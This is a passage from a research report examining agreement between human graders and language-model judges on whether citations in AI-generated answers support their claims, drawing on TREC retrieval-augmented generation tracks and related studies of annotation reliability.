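| Agreement on "less than full" | 90% | 29% |

The second pair's low kappa reflects a real problem, because these graders rarely agree on which citations fall short, and audits are usually meant to find those citations. But so few citations fall short that kappa also depends on a handful of cases. In a test of *ragR* (2026), a software package for evaluating systems that answer from retrieved text, one person marked all 30 statements in a set as supported and the other marked 29. They agreed on 96.7% of the statements, but chance agreement was also 96.7%, so kappa was 0.

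Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For a question with two possible answers, it uses 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of one answer. This makes chance agreement small when one answer dominates. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, recommends AC1 for lopsided labels. But in the table above, AC1 would be 0.80 for the first pair and 0.89 for the second, even though the second pair can't agree on the faulty citations. Reporting agreement separately for each grade avoids this problem. No statistic can make up for a very small sample, however. In the legal study, all three analysts graded only 10 citations from each of two datasets.

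*SimInter* (2026), which describes a system for simulating the users of recommender systems, shows how far raw agreement and kappa can diverge. Three people checked 105 claims against evidence. With the labels reduced to "at least partly supported" or not, each pair of graders agreed on 88.6% to 93.3% of the claims, but their kappas were only 0.11 to 0.37. The pair with the highest raw agreement had a kappa of 0.20, lower than that of a pair with 89.5% agreement. *SimInter* defends its overall support rate of 94% on the grounds that the rate stays at 91% or more whichever grader is left out, which is a fair defense of the total but doesn't help a developer who wants to know which claims to fix.

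### What 82% agreement means in the 2023 audit

Liu and colleagues had three workers grade each of 250 answers. Pairs of workers agreed 82.0% of the time on whether a citation supports its statement, 82.2% on the joint judgment and 94.6% on whether a statement needs a citation. The paper does not report kappa.

The released grades allow a rough estimate of kappa. In the version that Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues analyzed, 52% of the grades are full support, 11% partial and 36% none. Two workers who assigned grades at random in those proportions would agree on about 42% of citations. With observed agreement of 82%, kappa would be (0.82 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.69.

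Liu and colleagues do not say whether they merged any grades before measuring agreement, so any kappa calculated from their 82% is only an illustration. It is about 0.64 if they counted partial support as no support, and about 0.61 if they counted it as full support. Kappa also depends on the mix of grades. With the shares in the smaller set released for research on automatic judges (73% full, 17% partial and 10% none), it falls to 0.58. All of these values are well above chance, but calling this "high agreement", as Liu and colleagues do, is generous.

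Chance could account for much of the 94.6% agreement, because nearly every statement needs a citation under their rule. If 95% of statements needed one, two workers would agree about 90.5% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.43. If the 94.6% also includes statements that were kept automatically because they had a citation, the workers could not have disagreed about those.

Liu and colleagues also compared each worker with the majority and report an F1 of 91.1 for the joint judgment. This adds almost nothing to the pairwise agreement of 82.2%, from which a similar figure can be calculated. Three people answering yes or no either all agree or split two to one, so that agreement rate means they were unanimous on about 73% of statements and split on 27%. One answer in three is in the minority on each split statement, so about 9% of all answers differ from the majority and 91% match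 it.

Disagreement of this size doesn't overturn the audit's main results. Careless mistakes in both directions partly cancel out over thousands of judgments, and Bing Chat's lead of almost 17 points in citation precision is too large for them to explain. They could explain the gap of 0.7 points between perplexity.ai and NeevaAI. The effect of a worker who is always strict is harder to average out, unless each worker graded a similar share of every engine's answers.

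### Agreement in other studies

Rashkin and colleagues trained their annotators more thoroughly when they tested the "according to the source" rule. Nine full-time annotators began with a pilot, writing a reason for every judgment. The researchers sent back corrections and added difficult cases to the guidelines. Five annotators then judged each example, yes or no. Any two agreed 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the dataset. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with any number of graders, was between 0.69 and 0.79. It was lowest for summaries of news articles, which also took the longest to judge.

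Kamoi and colleagues used a three-example test to qualify 23 crowd workers. Five workers graded each of the smaller claims in the *WiCE* development data, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.62. These workers had a harder job because they had an extra grade to choose from and the cited articles averaged about 120 sentences.

*ExpertQA* has no comparable figure because nobody repeated the experts' judgments independently. Instead, Malaviya and colleagues reviewed the experts' labels for 60 questions in engineering and 60 in medicine, fields they knew, and agreed with more than 85% of them for most kinds of label. This is probably higher than the agreement between independent graders would be, since it is easier to accept an existing label than to arrive at the same one alone.

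In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), two people checked 250 scientific claims against candidate evidence. They agreed on 94.4% of the main labels (kappa 0.73, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.85). For 215 claims, both decided that there was not enough information, but they chose the same type of insufficiency for only 54.9% of these (kappa 0.36).

| Study | Graders | Labels | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
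|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues | 5 of 9 trained staff | Yes or no | 88–92% | α 0.69–0.79 |
| Kamoi and colleagues | 5 of 23 crowd workers | Three grades | Not given | α 0.62 |
| Liu and colleagues | 3 of 34 crowd workers | Three grades, possibly merged | 82.0% | κ about 0.6–0.7 (estimate) |
| Malaviya and colleagues | 1 expert, reviewed by the researchers | Several kinds | Over 85% for most | Not given |
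| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 2 | Three grades | 91.4% | κ 0.85 |
| *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* | 2 | Five labels | 94.4% | κ 0.73 |
| *SimInter* | 3 | Four labels, merged into two | 89–93% | κ 0.11–0.37 |

The studies differ in too many ways for the table to show what produces good agreement. For example, the graders with the highest kappa read only short quotes, while Liu and colleagues' workers had to search whole web pages.

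Two graders can also agree well overall but disagree about which claims are partially supported. In Cochran's comparison of a retrieval system with a wiki, two people graded the same 100 cited claims, with instructions to be strict about the line between full and partial support. One chose partial support 10 times and the other 3 times. Even if the second person's three were all among the first person's ten, their agreement on that grade would be only 46%. The choice of grader also affected whether one system came out ahead. The two systems tied at 78% full support according to the first person's grades, but one led by 86% to 78% according to the second's. With only 50 claims per system, that lead could easily be due to chance.

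Graders can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a mistake or a lenient habit. Two experts from Rashkin and colleagues' team judged 50 examples from each of two datasets and settled on joint answers. On questions from conversations, the annotators agreed with each other 89% of the time but with the experts only 78% of the time. The experts were usually stricter. For example, the annotators accepted an answer saying that the musician John Mayer had created a charitable fund, but the experts did not. The source's sentence about who created the fund named only "mayer", although the next sentence gave his full name.

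### Mistakes and real ambiguity

The two sides in the Mayer case differed on whether a reader may assume that "mayer" is John Mayer, and neither necessarily misread anything. Rashkin and colleagues found that most disagreements with the experts came from vague wording in the source or the answer. If this is typical, graders would still disagree even if they were more careful.

Researchers have studied agreement between human graders most closely in textual entailment. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) summarizes two well-known experiments. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 crowd workers judge each of nearly 500 pairs of texts and concluded that the disagreements were more than noise. Nie and colleagues (2020) collected 100 labels for each of about 3,000 pairs, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them. The disagreement persisted for most of these pairs,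 but that proportion does not apply to ordinary examples.

If graders disagreed only because of occasional slips, there would usually be one clear favorite among 100 labels. But a persistent split doesn't prove that both answers are reasonable. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an entailment task in which usually only one label was correct, but people disagreed because they had trouble imagining an alternative situation.

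Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by asking people to reconsider their labels. Four annotators gave one or more labels to each of 500 pairs that Nie and colleagues had used, with a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and decided which made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reasons.

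According to one text, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the claim was that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the text gives no maximum price. One chose entailment and another chose contradiction, and both later rejected their own reasons, but two other annotators accepted the reason for contradiction.

In 188 of the 500 pairs, at least one label was an error by this definition. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed labels that their own annotators had rejected, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only labels that a majority of the other annotators accepted. Some of this rise was inevitable because removing unpopular labels increases agreement. The average number of acceptable labels per pair is more informative. It fell from 1.76 to 1.28 after the other annotators' review, which suggests that much of the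 disagreement was error but some was not.

Disputed support judgments are similarly a mix of errors and ambiguous cases. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) reexamined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including *WiCE*, *ExpertQA* and a set drawn from the 2023 audit. They used four language models to find examples where a model disagreed with the human label, then had other models discard those where the disagreeing model's reasoning was poor. Two researchers reviewed each of the remaining 344 examples and judged that the human label was wrong in 117 (6.7% of the whole collection), the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous.

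Missing context caused 38% of the ambiguous cases, for example when a document omits someone's full name. Another 30% came from vague wording, 20% from background knowledge that a grader might lack, and 10% from questions about numbers, such as whether a source that gives 1,000.3 supports "1,000".

The real rates could be higher, because the researchers never reviewed examples where all four models shared the human's mistake. But the reviewers read the models' reasoning as they worked, and a fluent argument may have swayed them. They also found these cases difficult, agreeing on only 52.4% of them in the first round.

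The corrections mostly moved examples out of the "not attributable" category. The 100 examples from the 2023 audit were originally split evenly between "attributable" and "not attributable". After the review, 57 were attributable, 35 were not and 8 were ambiguous. The 100 *ExpertQA* examples also started evenly split, and ended with 57 attributable, 29 not attributable and 14 ambiguous. One likely reason is that a grader can miss a supporting sentence in a long document, whereas a grader who reports support has usually found something.

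### What researchers can do about disagreement

Having several people grade each citation protects well against careless mistakes. If each of three graders independently makes such a mistake on one yes-or-no judgment in ten, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8% of judgments. Taking a majority helps much less when the right grade is ambiguous. If people in general are evenly split on a statement, the result depends on which three happened to grade it.

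Adding graders need not be prohibitively expensive, although cost is the usual objection. Liu and colleagues paid graders at most $1.00 per answer for roughly 5,450 answers, so grading every answer two more times would have added less than $11,000 in pay.

With three grades, researchers also need a rule for ties. When no grade had a majority in the *WiCE* development and test data, but two workers chose partial support and two chose no support, Kamoi and colleagues recorded partial support. They removed all other claims without a majority as too subjective, which excluded 12.5% of the sentences in the development set. The tie rule is reasonable, but it means that some partial grades reflect disagreement among the graders rather than a source that supports half of the claim. Removing the hardest cases also makes the task look more clear-cut than it is.

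Evidence quotes make a grade of full or partial support easy to check, because a second person can read them without searching the page. People often choose different quotes for the same grade. Among the *WiCE* workers who chose the majority grade, everyone selected exactly the same sentences for 56.1% of supported claims, but for only 34.4% of partially supported ones. These differences may be harmless, since an article may state the same fact twice. A bigger weakness is that a grade of no support comes with no quote to check. When only some grades can get a second opinion, these are the best ones to choose, given the direction of Seo and colleagues' corrections.

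Adjudication, in which graders or a senior colleague settle each disagreement, works best when the decision becomes a rule. A guideline on surnames would settle the Mayer case and every similar one. Such a rule makes graders more consistent, but that consistency doesn't show that a typical reader would agree with the rule. Researchers should calculate agreement before adjudication, as in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, because afterwards there is only one set of labels. A quicker first step is to have graders review their own labels alongside other people's reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, this took each annotator about 15 hours, compared with 26 hours for the original labeling.

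When no sensible rule can settle an ambiguous case, researchers can keep all the grades instead of choosing one. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that entailment research should treat such variation as part of how language works and try to detect ambiguous cases. Graders can often help identify these cases by reporting when they are unsure. In the human study for *VeriTrail* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported claims, alpha fell to 0.38 on claims where at least one grader reported being unsure. *VeriTrail* suggests publishing the distribution of labels alongside the single label.

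Auditors can also use a distribution to report a range. In the 2023 audit's sample, the three workers split on about 27% of joint judgments, so the share of sampled statements counted as fully supported would be about 27 percentage points higher if one yes were enough than if all three were required.

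## People and language models grading the same citations at TREC

Having several people grade every citation is expensive, so many researchers use a language model instead. They then need to know whether the model's grades lead to the same conclusions as people's would. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual set of competitions for search systems, tested this in 2024 and 2025 by having people and models grade the same citations.

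The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs TREC. Soboroff and Awad (2026) explain in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* that each competition, or track, has a collection of documents and a set of questions called topics. A team submits a run, which is one system's output for all the topics, and NIST's assessors grade it. Most of the assessors are retired intelligence analysts, and NIST trains them for each track. In 2025, 73 groups from 23 countries took part.

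TREC's assessors have traditionally judged whether a document is relevant to a topic. People disagree about relevance, and the same person may judge differently on another day. Soboroff and Awad defend the method because comparisons between systems stay stable even when the judgments change. By that standard, a model could grade citations well enough to rank systems and still be wrong about many individual citations.

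### The 2024 comparison

Thakur and colleagues ran the support evaluation for TREC's 2024 retrieval-augmented generation track. Teams submitted 146 runs to the two tasks that involved writing answers, but the budget covered evaluating only 45, at most two per team in each task. In 31 of these runs the system retrieved its own passages, and in the other 14 it used passages that the organizers had retrieved. The topics were recent queries from Bing's logs that call for long answers, such as the one about Taylor Swift's age and relationships.

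The assessors graded pairs, each consisting of a sentence and the first passage it cited. They graded 6,742 pairs from 22 topics without help. For 4,165 pairs from another 14 topics, they also saw the grade from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4o graded one pair at a time and gave no explanations. Thakur and colleagues also tried giving it several passages at once, but thought it did better with one.

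The percentages below are for the 6,742 pairs that assessors graded without help. They come from *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), a shorter version of the study.

| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: full | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% | 40.8% |
| Assessor: partial | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% | 24.5% |
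| Assessor: none | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% | 34.7% |
| Total | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% | 100% |

The assessor and GPT-4o chose the same grade for 30.4 + 11.9 + 13.7 = 56.0% of the pairs. Expected chance agreement is 33.9%, so kappa is about 0.33. Most disagreements were by one step, and the two chose opposite ends of the scale for only 7.4% of pairs. If a one-step disagreement counts half as much as a two-step one, kappa rises to 0.43.

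Agreement was lowest for partial support. By the measure used earlier for single grades, it was 39%, compared with 52% for no support and 70% for full support.

Thakur and colleagues call this high agreement, which is hard to accept for a kappa of 0.33. But they report no second assessor's grades for the same random set of pairs, so it is hard to say what a good result would have been. Two assessors might have agreed on 60% of the pairs or on 85%. The 82% agreement in the 2023 audit isn't a fair comparison, because its workers graded different answers and read whole web pages.

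### GPT-4o's higher grades

GPT-4o chose the higher grade for 30.8% of the pairs, and the assessor did so for 13.2%. In the most common disagreement, on about 1,000 pairs, GPT-4o chose partial support and the assessor chose no support. Their slightly different definitions don't explain this. The assessors' definition of no support was narrower, requiring the passage to be completely irrelevant, yet they chose that grade almost twice as often as GPT-4o.

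The effect of GPT-4o's lenient grading depends on how many points a partial grade earns. The table gives the average score over all 6,742 pairs under three scoring rules.

| Partial support counts as | Assessors | GPT-4o | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 40.8% | 46.1% | 5.3 |
| Half | 53.1% | 64.1% | 11.0 |
| Full | 65.3% | 82.0% | 16.7 |

GPT-4o gave 5.3 points more full support and 11.4 points more partial support than people did. If full support counts as 1 and partial support as *w*, GPT-4o's overall score is higher by 5.3 + 11.4*w* points. An audit that counts every citation with at least partial support would therefore report a figure 16.7 points higher with GPT-4o as the judge than with people, but only 5.3 points higher if it counted full support alone.

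The gap in the first row is small partly by chance, because most of the disagreements between the two judges canceled out in the total. Of all the pairs, 15.7% got full support only from GPT-4o and 10.4% only from the assessor, so they disagreed about full support on about a quarter of the pairs. A developer looking for citations to fix would get quite different lists from the two judges.

### Why the rankings still matched

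Thakur and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of runs that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. For weighted precision, which counts partial support as half, tau between the unaided assessors and GPT-4o was 0.884, so they ordered about 94% of the pairs the same way.

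A judge that is generous to every system leaves their order unchanged. The assessors gave the best run 0.79 and GPT-4o gave it 0.87, but both ranked it first. Averaging over the roughly 150 graded pairs in each run also removes a lot of noise. When Thakur and colleagues compared single answers instead of whole runs, tau was only 0.47, so the judges put roughly a quarter of the pairs of answers in opposite orders.

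The correlation is high partly because the comparison includes weak systems. The assessors' scores ran from about 0.1 to 0.8, and almost any judge can tell systems at opposite ends of that range apart. Ranking only the best systems is harder. The published scores include one run for which the two judges' results seem to cover different amounts of text (fewer than two sentences per answer for the assessors and 14 for GPT-4o). With that run removed, both judges have the same 19 runs at the top, but tau within that group is only about 0.71. Developers usually want to choose between good systems, so this lower figure is closer to the agreement they would see.

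Other researchers now treat the overall figure as a standard. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026), about an automatic judge for another TREC track, defends its rank correlations partly by comparing them with the "around 0.8" from the 2024 study. Such comparisons are fair only if the systems in both studies are similarly spread out.

A model might also give higher scores to text that it wrote itself. Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) warn of this self-preference in *Auto-Judge*, a benchmark for testing automatic judges. They add that even two different models may work in similar ways, so a high score may reflect the similarity between writer and judge instead of the quality of the answer.

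The 2024 scores show little sign that GPT-4o favored its own writing. Judging by their names, four runs were written only by GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored them 9 to 12 points higher than the assessors did, which is about the average difference for all runs. None of the four ranked higher under GPT-4o's scores than under the assessors', and one fell from 13th to 20th. Four runs are too few to be conclusive, but a more controlled experiment had a similar result. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), researchers planted small contradictions in the source material that models wrote from, then had several models judge the same answers against the original sources. They found no robust evidence that a model overlooks more of the resulting errors when it wrote the answer itself.

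### Re-grading the disagreements

When a person and a model disagree, the person may be wrong, so Thakur and colleagues drew 15 disagreements at random from each topic, 537 in all, and had another person grade them from scratch. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, also graded them, using the same prompt as GPT-4o.

| | Match with GPT-4o | Match with assessor | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| New grader, pairs graded without help | 51% | 31% | 18% |
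| New grader, pairs graded with GPT-4o's label in view | 52% | 37% | 11% |

For the pairs graded without help, the new grader's kappa was 0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the original assessor, which is no better than chance. With about 330 of these pairs, GPT-4o's 20-point lead is too large to be explained by which pairs happened to be sampled. Thakur and colleagues conclude that models can be a reliable alternative to people for this work.

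The evidence is weaker than it looks because the new grader saw only the 44% of pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o disagreed. Neither could gain an advantage on the other 56%, where they had chosen the same grade, so a 20-point lead on the disagreements comes to a lead of about 9 points across all pairs. The assessor and GPT-4o may also have made the same mistake on some of the pairs where they agreed, and the new grader had no chance to catch it.

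There was also only one new grader, who chose full support for half of the disputed pairs. The original assessors had chosen no support for 47% of them, and GPT-4o had chosen partial support for about half. A lenient grader tends to agree with the more lenient judge. Marking every disputed pair as full support without reading it would have matched GPT-4o on about 36% of the pairs graded without help and the assessor on about 24%. Leniency can't explain GPT-4o's whole lead, because kappa accounts for how often each judge uses each grade, but a stricter grader might have produced a much smaller lead.

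Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o over the assessors even more clearly, with a kappa of 0.60 for GPT-4o and −0.20 for the assessors. This adds little support for GPT-4o's grades, because the two models were given the same prompt and both chose partial support for about half of the disputed pairs, which neither of the people did. A shared tendency like this produces agreement whether or not the grades are right. Thakur and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that different models tend to choose similar labels.

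The re-grading does show that the assessors' grades can't be assumed correct. If a careful second reader rejects the assessor's grade in about two thirds of the disputed cases, some of the model's apparent errors are the assessor's. Seo and colleagues found the same when they reexamined human labels in other datasets. In a better test, several people would grade a random sample of all the pairs, including those where the first two judges agreed. NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* (2025) page lists the citation assessments among the track's public data, so another team could do this.

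### Mistakes on both sides

Thakur and colleagues also looked for patterns in the errors. They describe three for GPT-4o:

- **It confuses terms with similar meanings.** For example, it failed to distinguish police from security specialists.
- **It overlooks the end of a sentence and chooses full support.** With the sentence about Macquarie Island, this would mean confirming the humidity and never checking the location.
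- **It gives partial support for a shared topic.** A judge with this habit would give partial support to the claim about California's highest gasoline price because the cited article is about gasoline prices.

Only the first of these examples comes from the study. The other two apply its descriptions to cases from earlier in the report.

The assessors made two kinds of mistake:

- **They miss evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage and choose no support.** One sentence says that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated and calls the romance age-appropriate. The passage gives both ages and uses the same description, but the assessor found no support. GPT-4o chose full support.
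- **They choose full support when the passage contains no evidence.** This happened with the sentence about Harry Styles, where the assessor may have relied on memory.

In the most common disagreement, GPT-4o chose partial support and the assessor chose none. Given these patterns, GPT-4o may have given credit for a shared topic, or the assessor may have missed a supporting phrase. Breaking down the new grader's choices by type of disagreement would help distinguish these explanations, but Thakur and colleagues report only the totals.

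Some of the published verdicts are open to dispute. One sentence describes a relationship of Swift's as controversial because of the age difference. The printed excerpt of the passage gives the two ages and the writer's disapproval but doesn't mention a controversy. GPT-4o chose partial support, and Thakur and colleagues count this as an error, although the choice is defensible under their definition. If this is an error, GPT-4o was too strict, which isn't among the three patterns they describe.

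In another case, the text to be graded says that an age difference was a factor in a breakup and that Swift's relationships with people closer to her own age were easier. The printed part of the passage covers the age difference but not the other relationships. The assessor chose full support, while GPT-4o chose partial. The assessor seems to have overlooked the end of the text, the mistake that Thakur and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o.

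### Grading with the model's label in view

When assessors could see GPT-4o's grade, the exact match rose from 56% to 72%, and kappa rose from 0.33 to about 0.57. Seeing the grade may have helped them notice evidence they would have missed, or it may have anchored them, keeping their answers close to the one they had already seen.

The disagreements that became rarer fit anchoring fairly well. Pairs that GPT-4o graded as partial support and the assessor graded as no support fell from 15.1% to 8.5%, and the other common one-step disagreements fell by almost half. But pairs that GPT-4o graded as full support and the assessor graded as no support rose slightly, from 5.9% to 6.3%. The assessors seem to have accepted the model's grade in borderline cases and overruled it when they felt sure.

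Where assessors in this condition still disagreed with GPT-4o, a new grader sided with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the assessors only 37% of the time, as the table of re-graded pairs shows. Many of the assessors' corrections were therefore not obvious to another person. Thakur and colleagues suggest that the assessors agreed with GPT-4o unless it had made an obvious mistake, but if so, the new grader should usually have sided with the assessors.

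The two conditions also covered different topics, and the second set may have been easier. GPT-4o's grades were similar in both (46% full, 36% partial and 18% none in the first, and 49%, 32% and 19% in the second), which makes a large difference in the material less likely. To measure anchoring properly, researchers would have to use the same pairs and randomly choose which assessors see the label.

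Higher agreement on individual grades did not bring the rankings closer together. Tau for weighted precision was 0.792 with the labels in view and 0.884 without them. The lower figure is probably due to having fewer topics, which left only about 93 graded pairs per run to average over. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), which examined judgments of document relevance in the same track, also found that help from a model didn't appear to increase the correlation with fully manual judgments, and that people were stricter than the model.

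If people see the model's grade before assigning their own, an auditor also cannot use their grades as an independent test of that model, because seeing its grade may account for some of the agreement.

### A new judge and longer questions in 2025

The 2025 track replaced short queries with requests of several sentences. In one, the writer wants to know how sports affect society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of different sports. Upadhyay and colleagues report support grades for 17 of these requests from NIST assessors and from GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. Both again used three grades and judged only the first citation in each sentence.

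Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS 120B is a reliable substitute for people for scoring whole runs, but this holds only for the rough order of the systems, not for their scores. In all 49 runs compared, weighted precision was higher with the model's grades than with the assessors', by an average of 14 points. The average difference between GPT-4o and the unaided assessors in 2024 was about 11 points. The models, topics and systems all changed between the two years, so the larger gap doesn't mean that GPT-OSS 120B grades more leniently than GPT-4o.

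The difference was also far from constant, as these five runs show:

| Run | Assessors | GPT-OSS 120B | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 84.4% | 95.2% | 10.9 |
| cluster-generation | 74.8% | 79.2% | 4.4 |
| gpt41 | 57.3% | 63.2% | 6.0 |
| lg_nt_q4d12l3_c | 49.5% | 80.4% | 30.9 |
| hltcoe-gpt5.searcher | 41.2% | 68.0% | 26.8 |

Subtracting 14 points from the model's score would come close to the assessors' score for the first run but be far off for the fourth, which ranked 21st with the assessors and 6th with the model. Tau for the 49 runs is about 0.78. Including the few runs at the bottom of both rankings would raise it slightly. The names of the third and fifth runs suggest that both used models from OpenAI, the developer of the judge, yet one gained much less than average and the other much more. A simple preference for text from the same developer would not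 produce that pattern.

A high support score from either judge also doesn't mean that an answer is complete. The run no-llm-refined had the best support scores from both judges, but it came last among the 20 runs that assessors checked for coverage, dealing with an average of only 16% of the subtopics in a request. The run with the best coverage, 70%, had a weighted precision of 36% from the assessors. The no-llm-refined run may have stayed so close to its sources that its citations were almost certain to support its claims, as happened in the ALCE study's copying experiments.

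### A larger gap in reports on the news

In RAGTIME, another 2025 track, systems wrote reports based on news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) reports that assessors used the three grades, but only full support earned credit. A sentence counted as supported only if every document it cited fully supported it by itself. The sentence about cycling's two benefits would fail under this rule, even though its two sources together fully support it.

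An automatic system built on Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored the same short reports. Across 46 of the multilingual runs, its scores for sentence support were on average about 33 points higher than those based mainly on people's grades. In 2024, GPT-4o's scores had been only 5 points higher than people's when partial support counted as zero. A strict scoring rule therefore doesn't guarantee that totals from models and people will be similar.

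The rankings also matched less well, with a tau of 0.663. The automatic system scored one run at 96% and another at 77%. In the scores based mainly on people's grades, the same runs got 56% and 55%.

Almost a third of the grades on the human side of this comparison came from a language model. Because of an error in assigning the work, people graded only 17,071 of the 25,032 pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini graded the other 7,961. Lawrie and colleagues checked the model by having it grade a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had already judged. Its precision was 0.815 and its recall 0.814, meaning that about four in five of its positive decisions matched a person's, and that it found about four in five of the people's positive decisions. Lawrie and colleagues admit that this is less accurate than they would like, but they found similar agreement when they checked a small sample of the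 assessors' work themselves.

Lawrie and colleagues also tested how much the missing grades could matter by counting all the missing pairs as supported, and then all of them as unsupported. The ranking that used GPT-5 Mini's grades was very close to the ranking that counted them as unsupported (tau 0.91) and far from the one that counted them as supported (0.48). They infer that GPT-5 Mini was a strict judge. But if precision and recall refer to the "supported" label, GPT-5 Mini used that label about as often as people did in the test sample, because the two scores were nearly equal. The missing pairs may instead have contained more bad citations than the rest. Either way, some of the 33-point gap may be a difference between two models.

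Farzi and colleagues built their benchmark to make such comparisons routine. It reuses systems' answers and people's grades from the 2025 tracks. The organizers withhold the grades for a time so that new models can't learn them in training, and they can also alter the cited documents to test whether planted text misleads a judge. TREC 2026 includes a related task, TREC Auto-Judge, in which teams had until 14 October 2026 to submit automatic judges' scores for every run in a track.

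## How automatic judges handle partial support, and how the judge changes the result

GPT-4o and the assessors at TREC agreed less about partial support than about either of the other grades. Other automatic judges also have the most trouble with partial support, and some can't assign it at all. In 2024, Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues tested nine automatic scorers on 12,681 pairs of statements and citations from the 2023 audit. People had graded 6,616 of these pairs as full support, 1,445 as partial and 4,620 as none. Each scorer gave every pair a score, and the researchers checked whether better-supported statements got higher scores.

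### Why an entailment score is not a grade

AutoAIS, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, was the best scorer overall. It outputs 1 if a source supports a statement and 0 if it doesn't. The probability it gave to the output 1 served as a finer score.

They measured performance with ROC-AUC, which compares two grades at a time. For full versus no support, it is the chance that a randomly chosen claim-citation pair with full support scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with none. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

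| Scorer | Full vs. none | Full vs. partial | Partial vs. none |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS | 92.6% | 82.3% | 73.9% |
| BERTScore | 91.6% | 75.9% | 78.7% |
| GPT-3.5, choosing 0, 1 or 2 | 57.8% | 52.8% | 55.5% |

AutoAIS does worst at telling partial support from none because its entailment model is trained to classify whether a whole statement follows from a source. If a page confirms that Macquarie Island is humid but not where it is, a statement that makes both claims doesn't follow from the page. A good model should therefore give it a probability close to 0, just as it would for an irrelevant page. A probability of 0.5 indicates uncertainty about whether the whole statement follows, not that the source supports half of it.

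Some individual AutoAIS scores show the problem. One statement contrasts love, which "leads to growth", with being in love, which is about ownership. The cited page supports only the part about growth, so a person graded the statement as partially supported, but AutoAIS gave it 0.0004. The statement about performance-enhancing drugs, which a person had graded as fully supported, got 0.055. A statement about treatments for carpal tunnel syndrome scored higher than both, although its source doesn't mention those treatments and a person graded it as having no support.

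BERTScore measures similarity instead of entailment, so a source that shares half of a statement's content can raise the score even if it doesn't support the whole statement. This may be why BERTScore is better than AutoAIS at separating partial support from none but worse at separating full from partial.

A scorer with a high ROC-AUC still needs two cutoffs before it can assign grades, one between no support and partial support and another between partial and full support. Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues didn't test any cutoffs, so their results don't show how many citations would get the right grade.

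Some of the apparent errors may also come from how the researchers prepared the pages. Most of the scorers could read only 512 tokens at a time, so the researchers cut each page into chunks of up to 150 words. They then gave the whole page's grade to the chunks that contained the evidence copied out by the human graders. If the evidence for a fully supported statement was split across two chunks, each chunk could be labeled "full support" while supporting only half of the statement, and a scorer would be right to give it a low score.

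### Labels that don't match the audit

The label counts in this study don't match the audit's published results. Even if every partial citation earned credit, only 64% of the citations (8,061 of 12,681) would count toward precision. The audit reported an average precision of 74.5% for the four engines. Weighting the engines differently is unlikely to explain the gap, because only YouChat, which rarely gave citations, scored as low as 64%.

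The judgments that Liu and colleagues released for research on automatic judges match the audit much more closely. They consist of 8,042 grades of full support, 1,900 of partial support and 1,095 of no support. An earlier version of the 2024 study, *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), identifies its data as the audit's "verifiability judgments". But it has the same 12,681 pairs as the later version, with fewer full and partial grades than Liu and colleagues' release and over four times as many grades of no support.

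Neither version explains the difference, which may come from dividing pages into chunks. Liu and colleagues warn that the copied evidence doesn't always appear in the text extracted from a page, so some supported pairs could have been lost, and chunks without evidence could have been added as extra examples of no support. If so, the 92.6% for distinguishing full support from no support is probably too high, because a random piece of a page is easier to reject than a relevant passage that doesn't support the claim.

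### Details that yes-or-no judges overlook

Many automatic judges answer only yes or no. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) compared such judges on seven datasets, including the 2023 audit and *ExpertQA*. It reduced all labels to "attributable" and "not attributable" and used equal numbers of each.

On the examples from the audit, GPT-4 was far too lenient. When prompted to answer directly, it wrongly accepted 33.2% of all the examples and wrongly rejected 3.5%. Only half of the examples were "not attributable", so it accepted about two thirds of the claims it should have rejected. When it reasoned step by step first, wrong acceptances fell to 19.5% and wrong rejections rose to 8.5%.

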